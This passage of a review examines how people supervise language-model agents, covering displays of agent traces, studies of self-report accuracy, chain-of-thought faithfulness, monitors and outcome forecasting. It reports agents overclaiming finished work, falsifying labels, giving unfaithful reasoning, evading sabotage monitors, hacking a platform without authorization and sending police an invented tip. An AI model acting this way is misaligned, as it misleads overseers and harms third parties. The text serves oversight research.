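These results could mean that Level 2 does not transfer from drones to language-model agents, because people cannot check free-form reasons about an open task as quickly as a few symbols. They could also mean that the displays were badly structured, and that a better one would make the errors easier to see.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* presented a model's solutions to school mathematics problems in four formats: plain text, text split into steps with coloured numbers, lines resembling computer code, and a graph whose nodes were the quantities in the problem. Each student saw ten solutions in one format and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The analysis covered 125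 students.

| Format | Correct judgements | Found the wrong step | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students were reliably more accurate with all three structured formats than with plain text, though not reliably faster. The reasoning was the same in every format, so the gain came from the presentation. However, nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 per cent, better than any group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether students can recognise sound reasoning. Finding the wrong step is a better measure because it is much harder to do by guessing, and the graph's advantage over plain text was even larger on that measure.

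The graph was the best format for mathematics, but the flowchart was the worst for the browsing agent, probably because catching an error depends on whether the display includes the fact that would prove the result wrong. A mathematics problem is small and self-contained, so everything the reader needs is on the screen. If the model adds two numbers that it should multiply, the graph shows the wrong operation between them. A flowchart of a browsing run may contain a box for finding the ticket prices, but the error is on a web page, or the agent never opened the right one.

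*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of long agent runs, found that 72 per cent of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. Showing people this evidence might therefore prevent many failures. But the software would first have to pick it out from the rest of the run, which comes close to finding the error. The other 28 per cent of failed runs contained no such evidence to show.

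Structure alone also failed in an experiment with written answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that broke a model's answers about research papers into separate claims and set the evidence beside each. People trusted the answers less but relied on them as much as before. The researchers think that checking took too much effort for the benefit people expected, and that without feedback people never learned when their doubts were justified.

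The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The effect of inconsistencies fits the finding that readers notice contradictions far more often than omissions.

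The experiments with browsing agents can't show whether findings about Level 2 transparency (showing an agent's reasoning) apply to these agents, because even people in the comparison conditions could read the full trace. They compared different ways of presenting the agent's process, whereas Mercado's drone experiment compared a plan alone with a plan plus its reasons. An equivalent experiment for browsing agents would give one group only the final answers and another group the answers and the trace, with half of the answers wrong. The closest existing tests are in question answering, where explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and helped them only slightly to predict a model's behavior.

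The evidence so far supports a narrower version of the second reading, that better structure helps people find errors when the display contains everything they need to check. With browsing agents, better structure has mainly saved time, though a moderate gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected in samples of 12 and 14 people. Showing people evidence that might contradict the result would probably help more than describing the process more neatly. The shop owner reading the agent's rule for matching customers has to think of families to see the problem, but a list of matched records with different first names would show the mother and daughter side by side.

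## Can a supervisor rely on what an agent says about itself?

Showing people evidence helps only if it reflects what the agent actually did. Chen and colleagues assumed this in their SAT model. They defined transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning, which does not address interfaces that are easy to understand but wrong. Their prediction about trust depends on the same assumption, because a fuller display can lower people's trust in an unreliable agent only if it reveals that the agent is unreliable.

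### Displays connected to the planner

In the operator experiments, it was safe to assume that an agent's reports about itself were accurate. Chen and colleagues based their transparency model partly on the belief-desire-intention framework, in which an agent is a program that stores its information about the world, its goals and its chosen plan as separate data. A designer who wants to show the agent's goal can have the display read it from memory.

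The robotic mule was an agent of roughly this kind. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, its software ranked competing "motivators", such as finishing the mission and staying able to pursue later goals, then chose an action and predicted the resources it would use. The icon on the soldier's screen showed the top-ranked motivator, which had determined the action.

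In other experiments, such as the convoy study and Mercado's, the researchers controlled the agent's reasons. A display could accurately show a program's reasoning even when the program was mistaken. In the 2024 experiment with vehicle choices, the oversight that led to bad advice also left a gap in the graph explaining that advice. A faulty sensor could still put a false reading on an operator's screen, but the machine would be acting on the same reading.

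A language model has no labelled goal or list of weighted criteria that a designer could display. It computes with billions of unlabelled numbers, and any reason the interface shows is text the model generated. That text may well be accurate, but the design does not guarantee it. A supervisor can check an agent's account of its actions against the action log, but there is no similar record of its reasons.

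### What 5,851 coding sessions showed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' accounts with their logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls, and about 83 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code. A language model split the agents' plans into steps and their self-reports into claims. Fixed rules then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into the same six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

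Omission is the share of the agent's actions that its self-report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so a self-report covered about 9 per cent of the actions. This is mainly because self-reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover only 7 per cent of a 59-action session. A claim to have updated all the tests would count as one action even if it summarized twelve edits.

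Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the self-report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, and the researchers compared this list with the log:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the listed actions that match the log, and recall is the share of the log that the list captures. The average F1 was 0.20, but F1 also depends on length. If a report correctly implies two edits and one command in a session of 59 actions, precision is 1, recall is 0.05 and F1 is 0.10.

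Omission and recoverability were nearly the same whether or not the session had gone well. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability was unrelated to how far the agent had departed from its plan. Sparse reports are therefore normal, and they give a supervisor almost no warning that something went wrong.

### Do reports drift towards the plan?

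Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent that abandons its plan tends to report as if it had followed it. They used two formulas:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of steps in the plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ number of claims − LCS(report, log) ÷ number of claims

LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest series of action types that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it did all three. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 0.33. All three claims match the plan and two match the log, so repair is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than what the agent did.

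In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 39 per cent. Reports did not generally lean towards the plan, but they leaned towards it more the further the agent departed from it (rank correlation 0.55). This relationship held when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three lists. They concluded that reports match the work when the agent keeps to its plan and shift towards the plan when it does not. They added that this does not show that the agent intended to mislead or that the reported outcomes are false.

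Some of this drift is built into the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any series of steps the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher repair can go, and controlling for length doesn't remove this effect. The sorting rules may add to the drift. They classified plans and reports by wording but tool calls mostly by the tool used, so they would probably misclassify a phrase the same way in a plan and its report. A fairer test would apply the formulas to reports from unrelated sessions and measure how much drift still appears. The drift is plausible, but its real size is uncertain.

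### The measure that failed

The study does not reliably establish how often the claims are true, which is what matters most to a supervisor. Where the rules could not match a claim to an action, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers checked 99 of these judgements by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67 per cent of the claims, and the human reader accepted 36 per cent. They agreed in 56 per cent of cases, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

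Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that the log did not support 35 per cent of claims. The true share is probably higher, since the model's errors mostly favoured the agent. The same leniency would be a problem for any product that uses one language model to check another's self-report. The study also relied on a model to extract the steps of a plan from text, and that extraction passed its check with an F1 of 0.81.

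The human reader rejected one agent's claim that all tests passed, because its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files. The reader also rejected another agent's claim that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, because its log contained no push, and a third agent's claim that it had opened a pull request (a proposal to merge code), because it had only inspected an automated run. A supervisor would have no reason to doubt any of these claims, because successful jobs normally end this way.

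Newer models may overclaim less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists overstating confidence and overclaiming success among the typical low-severity faults of the company's agents. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay about 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged lower-severity faults in 13.6 per cent of the tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 per cent with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both became rarer, but these totals include many other kinds of fault.

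The system card also describes a test by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which the model had to label data for a study. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction, so questioning an agent about its work is not a reliable check. Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from the low rate, because GPT-6 Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

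### Hints that go unmentioned

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. Many models generate a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. Many researchers assume that explanations are faithful, an assumption also built into the SAT model. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. About 22 per cent of the papers relied on this text as a true account of the model's reasoning, as did 38 per cent of those on autonomous systems.

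To test whether an explanation is faithful, experimenters introduce something that influences the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the correct option in the example questions was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position in new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

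The best-known test of models trained to reason at length is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the one behind the SAT model). They put an answer into the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledged using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, according to Barez and colleagues. Both models are now well behind current ones.

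Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see what it did. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its derivation reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored approximate sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

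Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness. A chain of thought can omit something and still be accurate about the rest, and they count some omissions as lost detail rather than falsehood. The tests also become less informative as models improve, because more capable models need hints less.

However, unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and gave reasons each time. In its own experiments, the reasoning also sometimes left out important parts of the decision.

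*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it, but that models often keep generating reasoning long after settling on an answer. If this holds for agents, an agent's reasoning in a long calculation deserves more trust than its one-line comment on why it opened a particular page, since choosing a page takes little reasoning.

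### The case for self-explanations

Faithfulness also has a practical meaning: an explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a yes/no question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

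normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 per cent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another, sometimes stronger, model wrote for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

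By the same formula, the 28 people in Hong and Roth's experiment gained only about 5 per cent from GPT-4's explanations. The two studies used different questions and models, so the gap may not be due to who read the explanations. But language models may gain more from an explanation than a human supervisor would.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong, with a rate of about 7 per cent for the larger models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. A supervisor who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly expected the car to go straight on both times.

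An explanation can help people predict what an agent will do without describing the process the agent used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, its account would have let anybody predict its answers to other sums, but it had used a different method. Prediction may be enough for everyday supervision, since a shop owner mostly needs to know which records the agent will treat as duplicates. It is not enough for someone investigating whether an agent deliberately underperformed.

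### Current models

The newest evidence is mixed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to October. They distinguish three ways a chain of thought can mislead, each needing its own test.

| What can go wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer, and the text only justifies it | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it |
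| The model needs the extra computation, but the words do not describe it | Alter or delete steps and see whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the text and see whether performance drops |

None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but still legible and informative.

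OpenAI's testers changed something in a task and then checked whether a second model, reading only the chain of thought, could tell that the change had influenced the answer. OpenAI reported that this was clearly harder with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes almost empty. In a set of health questions about a patient's opinion, the change shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning read like an independent judgement. Its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a supervisor would have learned more from them than from the reasoning.

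GPT-6 Astra can also shape its chain of thought on request. One test prompt asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the right answer. When the text was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the model followed such instructions 61 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show what the model does in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down.

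Most users do not see the full chain of thought. Only 11.5 per cent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had recorded summaries. According to Davies and Bearman, developers may withhold the original because competitors could train their own models on it and because it may contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. A supervisor who reads a summary therefore has to trust both the original text and the process that shortened it.

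### Reasoning text as a warning sign

Supporters of monitoring reply that reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, for example, the reader has learned something important. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation.

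The evidence supports the reply for software monitors. In OpenAI's tests without any pressure to hide, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, even though GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's. The reasoning matters most when the actions are ambiguous. Deleting a database looks bad in any log, but a poor result on a research task looks the same whether the failure was honest or deliberate. Davies and Bearman also cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorization. OpenAI has said that monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have caught it, had it been running.

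An agent's reasoning is less useful when the agent tries to hide something. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out secret sabotage alongside a genuine coding task. Monitors with access to its actions caught it much more often than monitors with access only to its reasoning. A sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. In one case, the model presented the forbidden step as a permitted test, which got it past another monitor with access to everything.

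These results suggest that a suspicious passage in a trace is a good reason to stop an agent or look more closely, but an innocent one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Nearly all of the findings concern software that reads every word, whereas a person running several agents will read very little of the text and may not see the original at all.

### Displays built from the record

The alternative is to build the display from records that the model did not write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the self-report beside the plan and the log, so the reader can see which planned steps took place. They would also treat claims about results differently from claims about actions. A claim to have edited a file should link to the edit, while a claim that the tests pass should link to the test run. If the log contains no such run, as with the agent that reported passing tests after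 only searching through them, the interface can mark the claim as unverified.

The most developed version is the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, designed it to find the decisions in a long run that a user ought to check. It works on either a finished code repository or the record of a session, in five steps:

1. The software divides the material into units of evidence, such as a tool call with its result. Each unit keeps its original content, an identifier and its location in the source.
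2. It groups units from the same activity into a "behavior". In a session, a behavior consists of a demand, an action and a response. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result.
3. It gathers related behaviors into scopes, and draws arrows between scopes where the evidence shows an explicit connection.
4. It selects what to show. For code, it takes the scopes that match the task's written requirements, adds their direct neighbours, and sets the source code beside the relevant passage of the requirements. For a session, it keeps the original order and separates the current activity from earlier ones.
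5. A language model, which Sun and colleagues call the monitor, reads this view and lists the decisions that the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

For the shop owner's agent, the request to remove duplicates would be the demand, the delete command would be the action, and the 380 removed rows would be the response. Fixed rules build the graph, so no model can add an event that never happened. The monitor can still misjudge the evidence, but its findings point to the original records, which the owner can open.

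### AgentMonBench

Sun and colleagues tested the graph on AgentMonBench, a benchmark they built with three sets of 100 software tasks. In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a task's instructions but left the code that implements them, and the monitor had to notice the choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered. In SilentSwap, they changed each program in five ways that its existing tests do not catch. For example, a program that should score answers by exact match might accept any answer with a similar meaning. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Each session stops just before the developer objects, and the monitor has to find the decision that caused the objection.

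Eight models acted as monitors, with either the raw material or the graph. The table shows their average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Set | Task for the monitor | Raw material | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Name the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Find the code concerned | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | Describe the change correctly | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SilentSwap | Find the code concerned | 0.41 | 0.56 |
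| FeedbackTrace | Name the decision to check | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Find a piece of the key evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped more with finding evidence than with understanding it, most clearly in SilentSwap. In SpecGAP, one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was slightly better at finding the relevant code with the graph but slightly worse at naming the missing requirements. Sun and colleagues conclude that retrieving evidence and interpreting a decision are separate abilities. The gains in finding evidence are also more reliable, because fixed rules scored them, while language models graded the rest. The lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study is a reason for caution about those grades, although Sun and colleagues averaged the grades of two models to reduce the risk.

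Long sessions remained difficult. Three of the monitors found key evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest FeedbackTrace sessions but only 42 per cent of the longest. The graph added about 11 points in the longest group, but the monitors still found no key evidence for nearly half of the decisions. Across all sessions, the best monitors with the graph reached only 61 per cent. The answer key may somewhat understate their performance, because it lists only a decision that a developer objected to, and a session can contain other decisions that deserve a check.

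Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the agent's check of an outside service had passed, but the record contained only a stored response from an earlier request. With the graph, Codex disclosed that nobody had confirmed the live connection. In another, an apparent improvement came from validation data that had leaked into training. Codex disclosed all five problems with the graph and none without it. These are five selected cases, and the study did not test whether people catch more errors with such a display. We can't assume they do, since people given clearer traces of browsing agents missed about as many errors as before.

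### What was done and why

A display built from the agent's log can show which files the agent changed, which commands it ran and what they returned. It can also show that the agent did not do something, such as run the tests, as long as the log covers everything the agent could do. It cannot show why the model chose one action over another. If an agent replaces exact matching with a looser rule, the log looks the same whether the model misread the instructions, copied a common practice or was trying to raise its score. The supervisor can restore the exact rule without knowing the reason, but needs the reason to judge whether the agent will do something similar next time.

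An experiment can sometimes show part of why an agent acted as it did. Mayne and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's principle by changing one detail and asking again. A supervisor could likewise run an agent twice on a copy of the data, changing one instruction between runs, and compare the results. This takes time and money, and a single pair of runs proves little because the same agent may act differently on identical input.

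An agent that writes code also leaves evidence that a supervisor can check without relying on the agent's own description. If the shop owner's agent finds duplicates by running a script, the script contains the matching rule that selected the records, just as the mule's display showed the motivator that decided its action. The owner can read that rule directly or use a tool that translates code into plain language. The script doesn't show why the model chose the rule, but it does show which customers the rule would merge. If the agent instead reads the records itself and picks out duplicates one by one, there is no rule to inspect, only its choices and whatever it writes about them.

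## Can a supervisor be told what an agent's actions will lead to, and how sure the agent is?

A script can show the shop owner which records an agent will delete, but not what will happen as a result. Level 3 of the SAT model covers an agent's projected outcomes and their uncertainty. Drone planners can make such projections because they work with a few actions whose effects engineers have already measured. Nobody has measured the effects of everything a software agent can do with a command line or a browser. Software agents can still estimate their chance of success, but in recent experiments most of their estimates were much too high.

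### How a drone planner predicts an outcome

In the invented port example, the planning software forecasts that the patrol will take 35 minutes, that the drone will land with 25 to 35 per cent of its battery left, and that it has a nine-in-ten chance of covering the whole fence. Simple calculations can produce these forecasts. If the route is 14 kilometres long and the drone flies at 24 kilometres an hour, the patrol takes 35 minutes. If the drone uses about 1.7 percentage points of battery a minute, the patrol uses about 60 points, so a drone that starts at 90 per cent lands with about 30. Wind changes the rate of use, so the software gets the range by repeating the calculation for the calmest and strongest likely winds. For coverage, it can simulate the flight a thousand times with slightly different winds and count the flights in which the camera covers the whole fence. If 900 flights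 do, the chance is nine in ten.

The drone has a short list of actions, such as climbing, turning, flying to a point and circling. Engineers know how much time and power each one takes, so the time and power a new plan will take can be predicted from the actions in it. The predictions can still be wrong, for example if the battery is old, but the model behind them covers everything the drone can do.

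A software agent has an unlimited range of possible actions. A browser can open any website, and a command line can run any program, including one the agent has just written. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a review by a different group from the one behind the SAT model, explain why effects are hard to foresee even when the action is familiar. Part of the relevant state may be hidden or out of date. A request for permission may appear after the agent has made its plan, and the state of some tools is visible only after they have run. A small action can also have a large effect, as when a single click confirms a destructive operation.

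A language model can write a plausible forecast of what most commands will do. The forecast may well be right, but it describes what a command usually does on a typical system, and the shop owner needs to know what it will do on this one. The forecast also describes a plan that the agent may later abandon.

Designers can make the effects of an agent's actions easier to predict, more like the drone's, by giving the agent fewer tools. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe interfaces that require an agent to choose from a set of operations and fill in the details, so that the service can check each request before carrying it out. If the shop owner's agent could only find records, merge two records or mark a record inactive, a developer could work out the effects of each operation in advance. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent, with tests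 and a record of its changes, may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates an account through the screen, though the narrow agent can do much less.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an agent sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page described the murder and had a form for sending information to the police. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not describe the killer.

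Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists actions involving sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police did not know about a false tip that Claude had submitted through a website until Anthropic told them that month. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

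Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on what the model was told never to do. The instructions banned buying things, signing in to sites or opening accounts on them, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Such a list works for a drone because its designers can go through every action it has and decide which to forbid. On the web, the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the page. Submitting a form might run a search or send a statement to a detective. A ban on all forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have stopped the agent from using much of the web.

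This outcome was easy to foresee. The form collected information for the police, so anyone who saw the invented text beside the name of the site could have predicted that it might waste investigators' time. The incident therefore shows how a list of forbidden actions fails, more than it shows a limit on prediction. It also shows that a projection should include effects on people other than the operator. A drone planner's forecasts mostly concern the operator's own mission, but Zhu and Cai point out that an agent's actions can affect people who never delegated anything to it, here the police and potentially the victim's family.

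Anthropic said the cases in its report had minimal real-world effect, but it still turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This was simpler than extending the list.

### Previews, dry runs, test copies and undo

Without a general model of outcomes, people who build and use agents have four partial substitutes. The first is a preview, which shows a change before it takes effect. For code, this is usually a list of the lines the agent will remove and add. For other tasks, it can be a draft email or a completed form. A preview is accurate about the change itself if the software applies exactly what it showed. It would have been enough for the police tip, where the harm was in the text. It helps less with a change to a program, because it doesn't show the other programs that depend on the altered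 line.

In a dry run, a program goes through its steps and lists what it would do without doing it. For example, a program that copies files can list the ones it would overwrite. This gives the supervisor a real projection, but only if the program's developers have built in the option, and some actions, such as submitting a tip to the police, don't have one.

Suppose the shop owner asks for a dry run before approving the deletion of the 380 suspected duplicates. The software looks up what depends on each record and reports that 31 of them have open orders. The owner didn't know this and can now set those records aside until the parcels have arrived. But the dry run doesn't show that each deletion will trigger an email to the customer. A separate mailing program checks the database every hour for closed accounts and emails the customers to confirm the closure. Since the dry run deletes nothing,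 the mailing program sends no emails. If the owner goes ahead, hundreds of customers will get an email saying the shop has closed their account, although nearly all of them still have one under the remaining record.

A dry run shows what one program would do, but another program sends the email in response. The owner would have to know the mailing program exists to ask about it. The dry run's result can also go out of date. If a customer places an order between the dry run and the real run, 32 records will have open orders.

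On a test copy, the agent deletes the records from a duplicate of the database. The woman in Ferris and Bonilla's case study tried each change to her healthcare platform this way. A copy can reveal the emails only if it includes the mailing program. If that program can reach the outside world, the test itself will send the emails, so a careful developer would switch it off, which would hide the problem again. The best arrangement sends all the copy's mail to a test inbox, where the owner would find 380 messages and see what was wrong.

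People testing an agent cannot duplicate a police department, a bank or a supplier's ordering system with all the people in it. Zhu and Cai conclude that the evidence for what agents can do is stronger than the evidence that they can recover safely from errors, and that researchers have often tested recovery only in settings they can reset.

Undo reduces the harm from a wrong prediction, but it doesn't help a supervisor predict outcomes. Developers can return files to an earlier version, and the shop owner can restore last night's backup, though this would also erase today's orders. Neither method can recall the emails once they are sent. An owner who can reverse one part of an action may forget that the other part is permanent, so a display should state what the undo button cannot reverse.

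The owner can also run a simple test by creating two records for themselves, having the agent delete one, and waiting a few hours. The closure email will then arrive in their own inbox. This works for effects that happen quickly and to every record, but it would miss one that applies only to customers with a subscription, for instance.

### Four kinds of doubt

Even after a dry run and a trial deletion, the agent and its supervisor may still be unsure what the person wants, whether the agent's information is correct, whether the agent will complete the task, and what else its actions will change. The table applies these doubts to the customer database.

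| Doubt about | In the shop owner's case | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Does the owner want the duplicates deleted, or only taken off the mailing list? | A question to the owner |
| The facts | Are these two records one customer, or a mother and daughter? | More data, such as first names |
| Success | Will the agent remove every duplicate without breaking the database? | Tests, and the agent's record on similar jobs |
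| Side effects | What else happens when a record disappears? | A dry run, a test copy or a trial deletion |

A single percentage hides these differences, because an agent that reports being 90 per cent sure might mean any of the four. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is right on all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

The doubts also call for different responses. The owner can settle the question about the mailing list in a few seconds, but the agent could work for an hour without getting any closer to an answer. The agent can often reduce a doubt about the facts on its own by looking further. In Grunde-McLaughlin's aquarium task, marking the youth price as a guess would have given people more information than lowering the overall confidence, because it would have shown them what to look up.

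### What uncertainty displays did for operators

The operator experiments support displays that tie uncertainty to a decision. Showing the planner's uncertainty helped Mercado's participants reject its wrong plans. Marking uncertain information did not help people who watched the robotic mule and had no decision to make. Mercado's planner also gave a reason for its uncertainty, such as fog that might slow a vehicle, and participants could weigh that reason against what they knew from other messages. In Wright's convoy experiment, participants had to work out for themselves how the age of a fog report affected the route.

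These patterns come from only a few experiments, which used different tasks. Each level of transparency added information to the one before, so the experiments don't show whether uncertainty information would help without the agent's reasoning. The experimenters also controlled the information, so when a plan was marked as uncertain, there was a real reason to doubt it. A software agent's statements of uncertainty come from the language model, so a supervisor first needs to know whether they reflect real reasons for doubt.

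### How to check an agent's confidence

The usual way to learn an agent's confidence is to ask for it. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, the researchers gave each model only the instructions before each task and asked for its probability of success as a number between 0 and 1. They asked five times and averaged the answers, because a model can give a different number each time. They then had each model attempt each task repeatedly, counted crashes as failures, and compared its predictions with the results.

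Overconfidence is the difference between the two:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of attempts that succeeded

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, states 90 per cent confidence each time, and succeeds in 13. Its success rate is 65 per cent, so it is overconfident by 25 points. A supervisor needs only a list of past tasks to calculate this. Twenty tasks are enough to show that 90 per cent is too high, but too few to estimate the true success rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent.

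*Blind Spots* also uses the Brier score, which penalises each prediction separately:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. In the example, each success adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the average over the 20 tasks is 0.29. An agent that always stated 50 per cent, which gives no information, would do better, with a score of 0.25. If this agent had stated 65 per cent each time, it would have scored 0.23, the best possible score for a single repeated figure.

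That improved agent would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check, because it would be the same for the 7 failures as for the 13 successes. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

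A figure for an agent's chance of success applies to one attempt. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten at a nightly job has about a 48% chance of getting through a week without a failure (0.9 to the seventh power).

### Do agents foresee their own failures?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three coding models that newer versions have since replaced. The models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, each requiring changes to about four files. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. This agent could read files but not run tests. The table compares the average estimates with the share of tasks the models solved.

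| Model | Solved | Estimate a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
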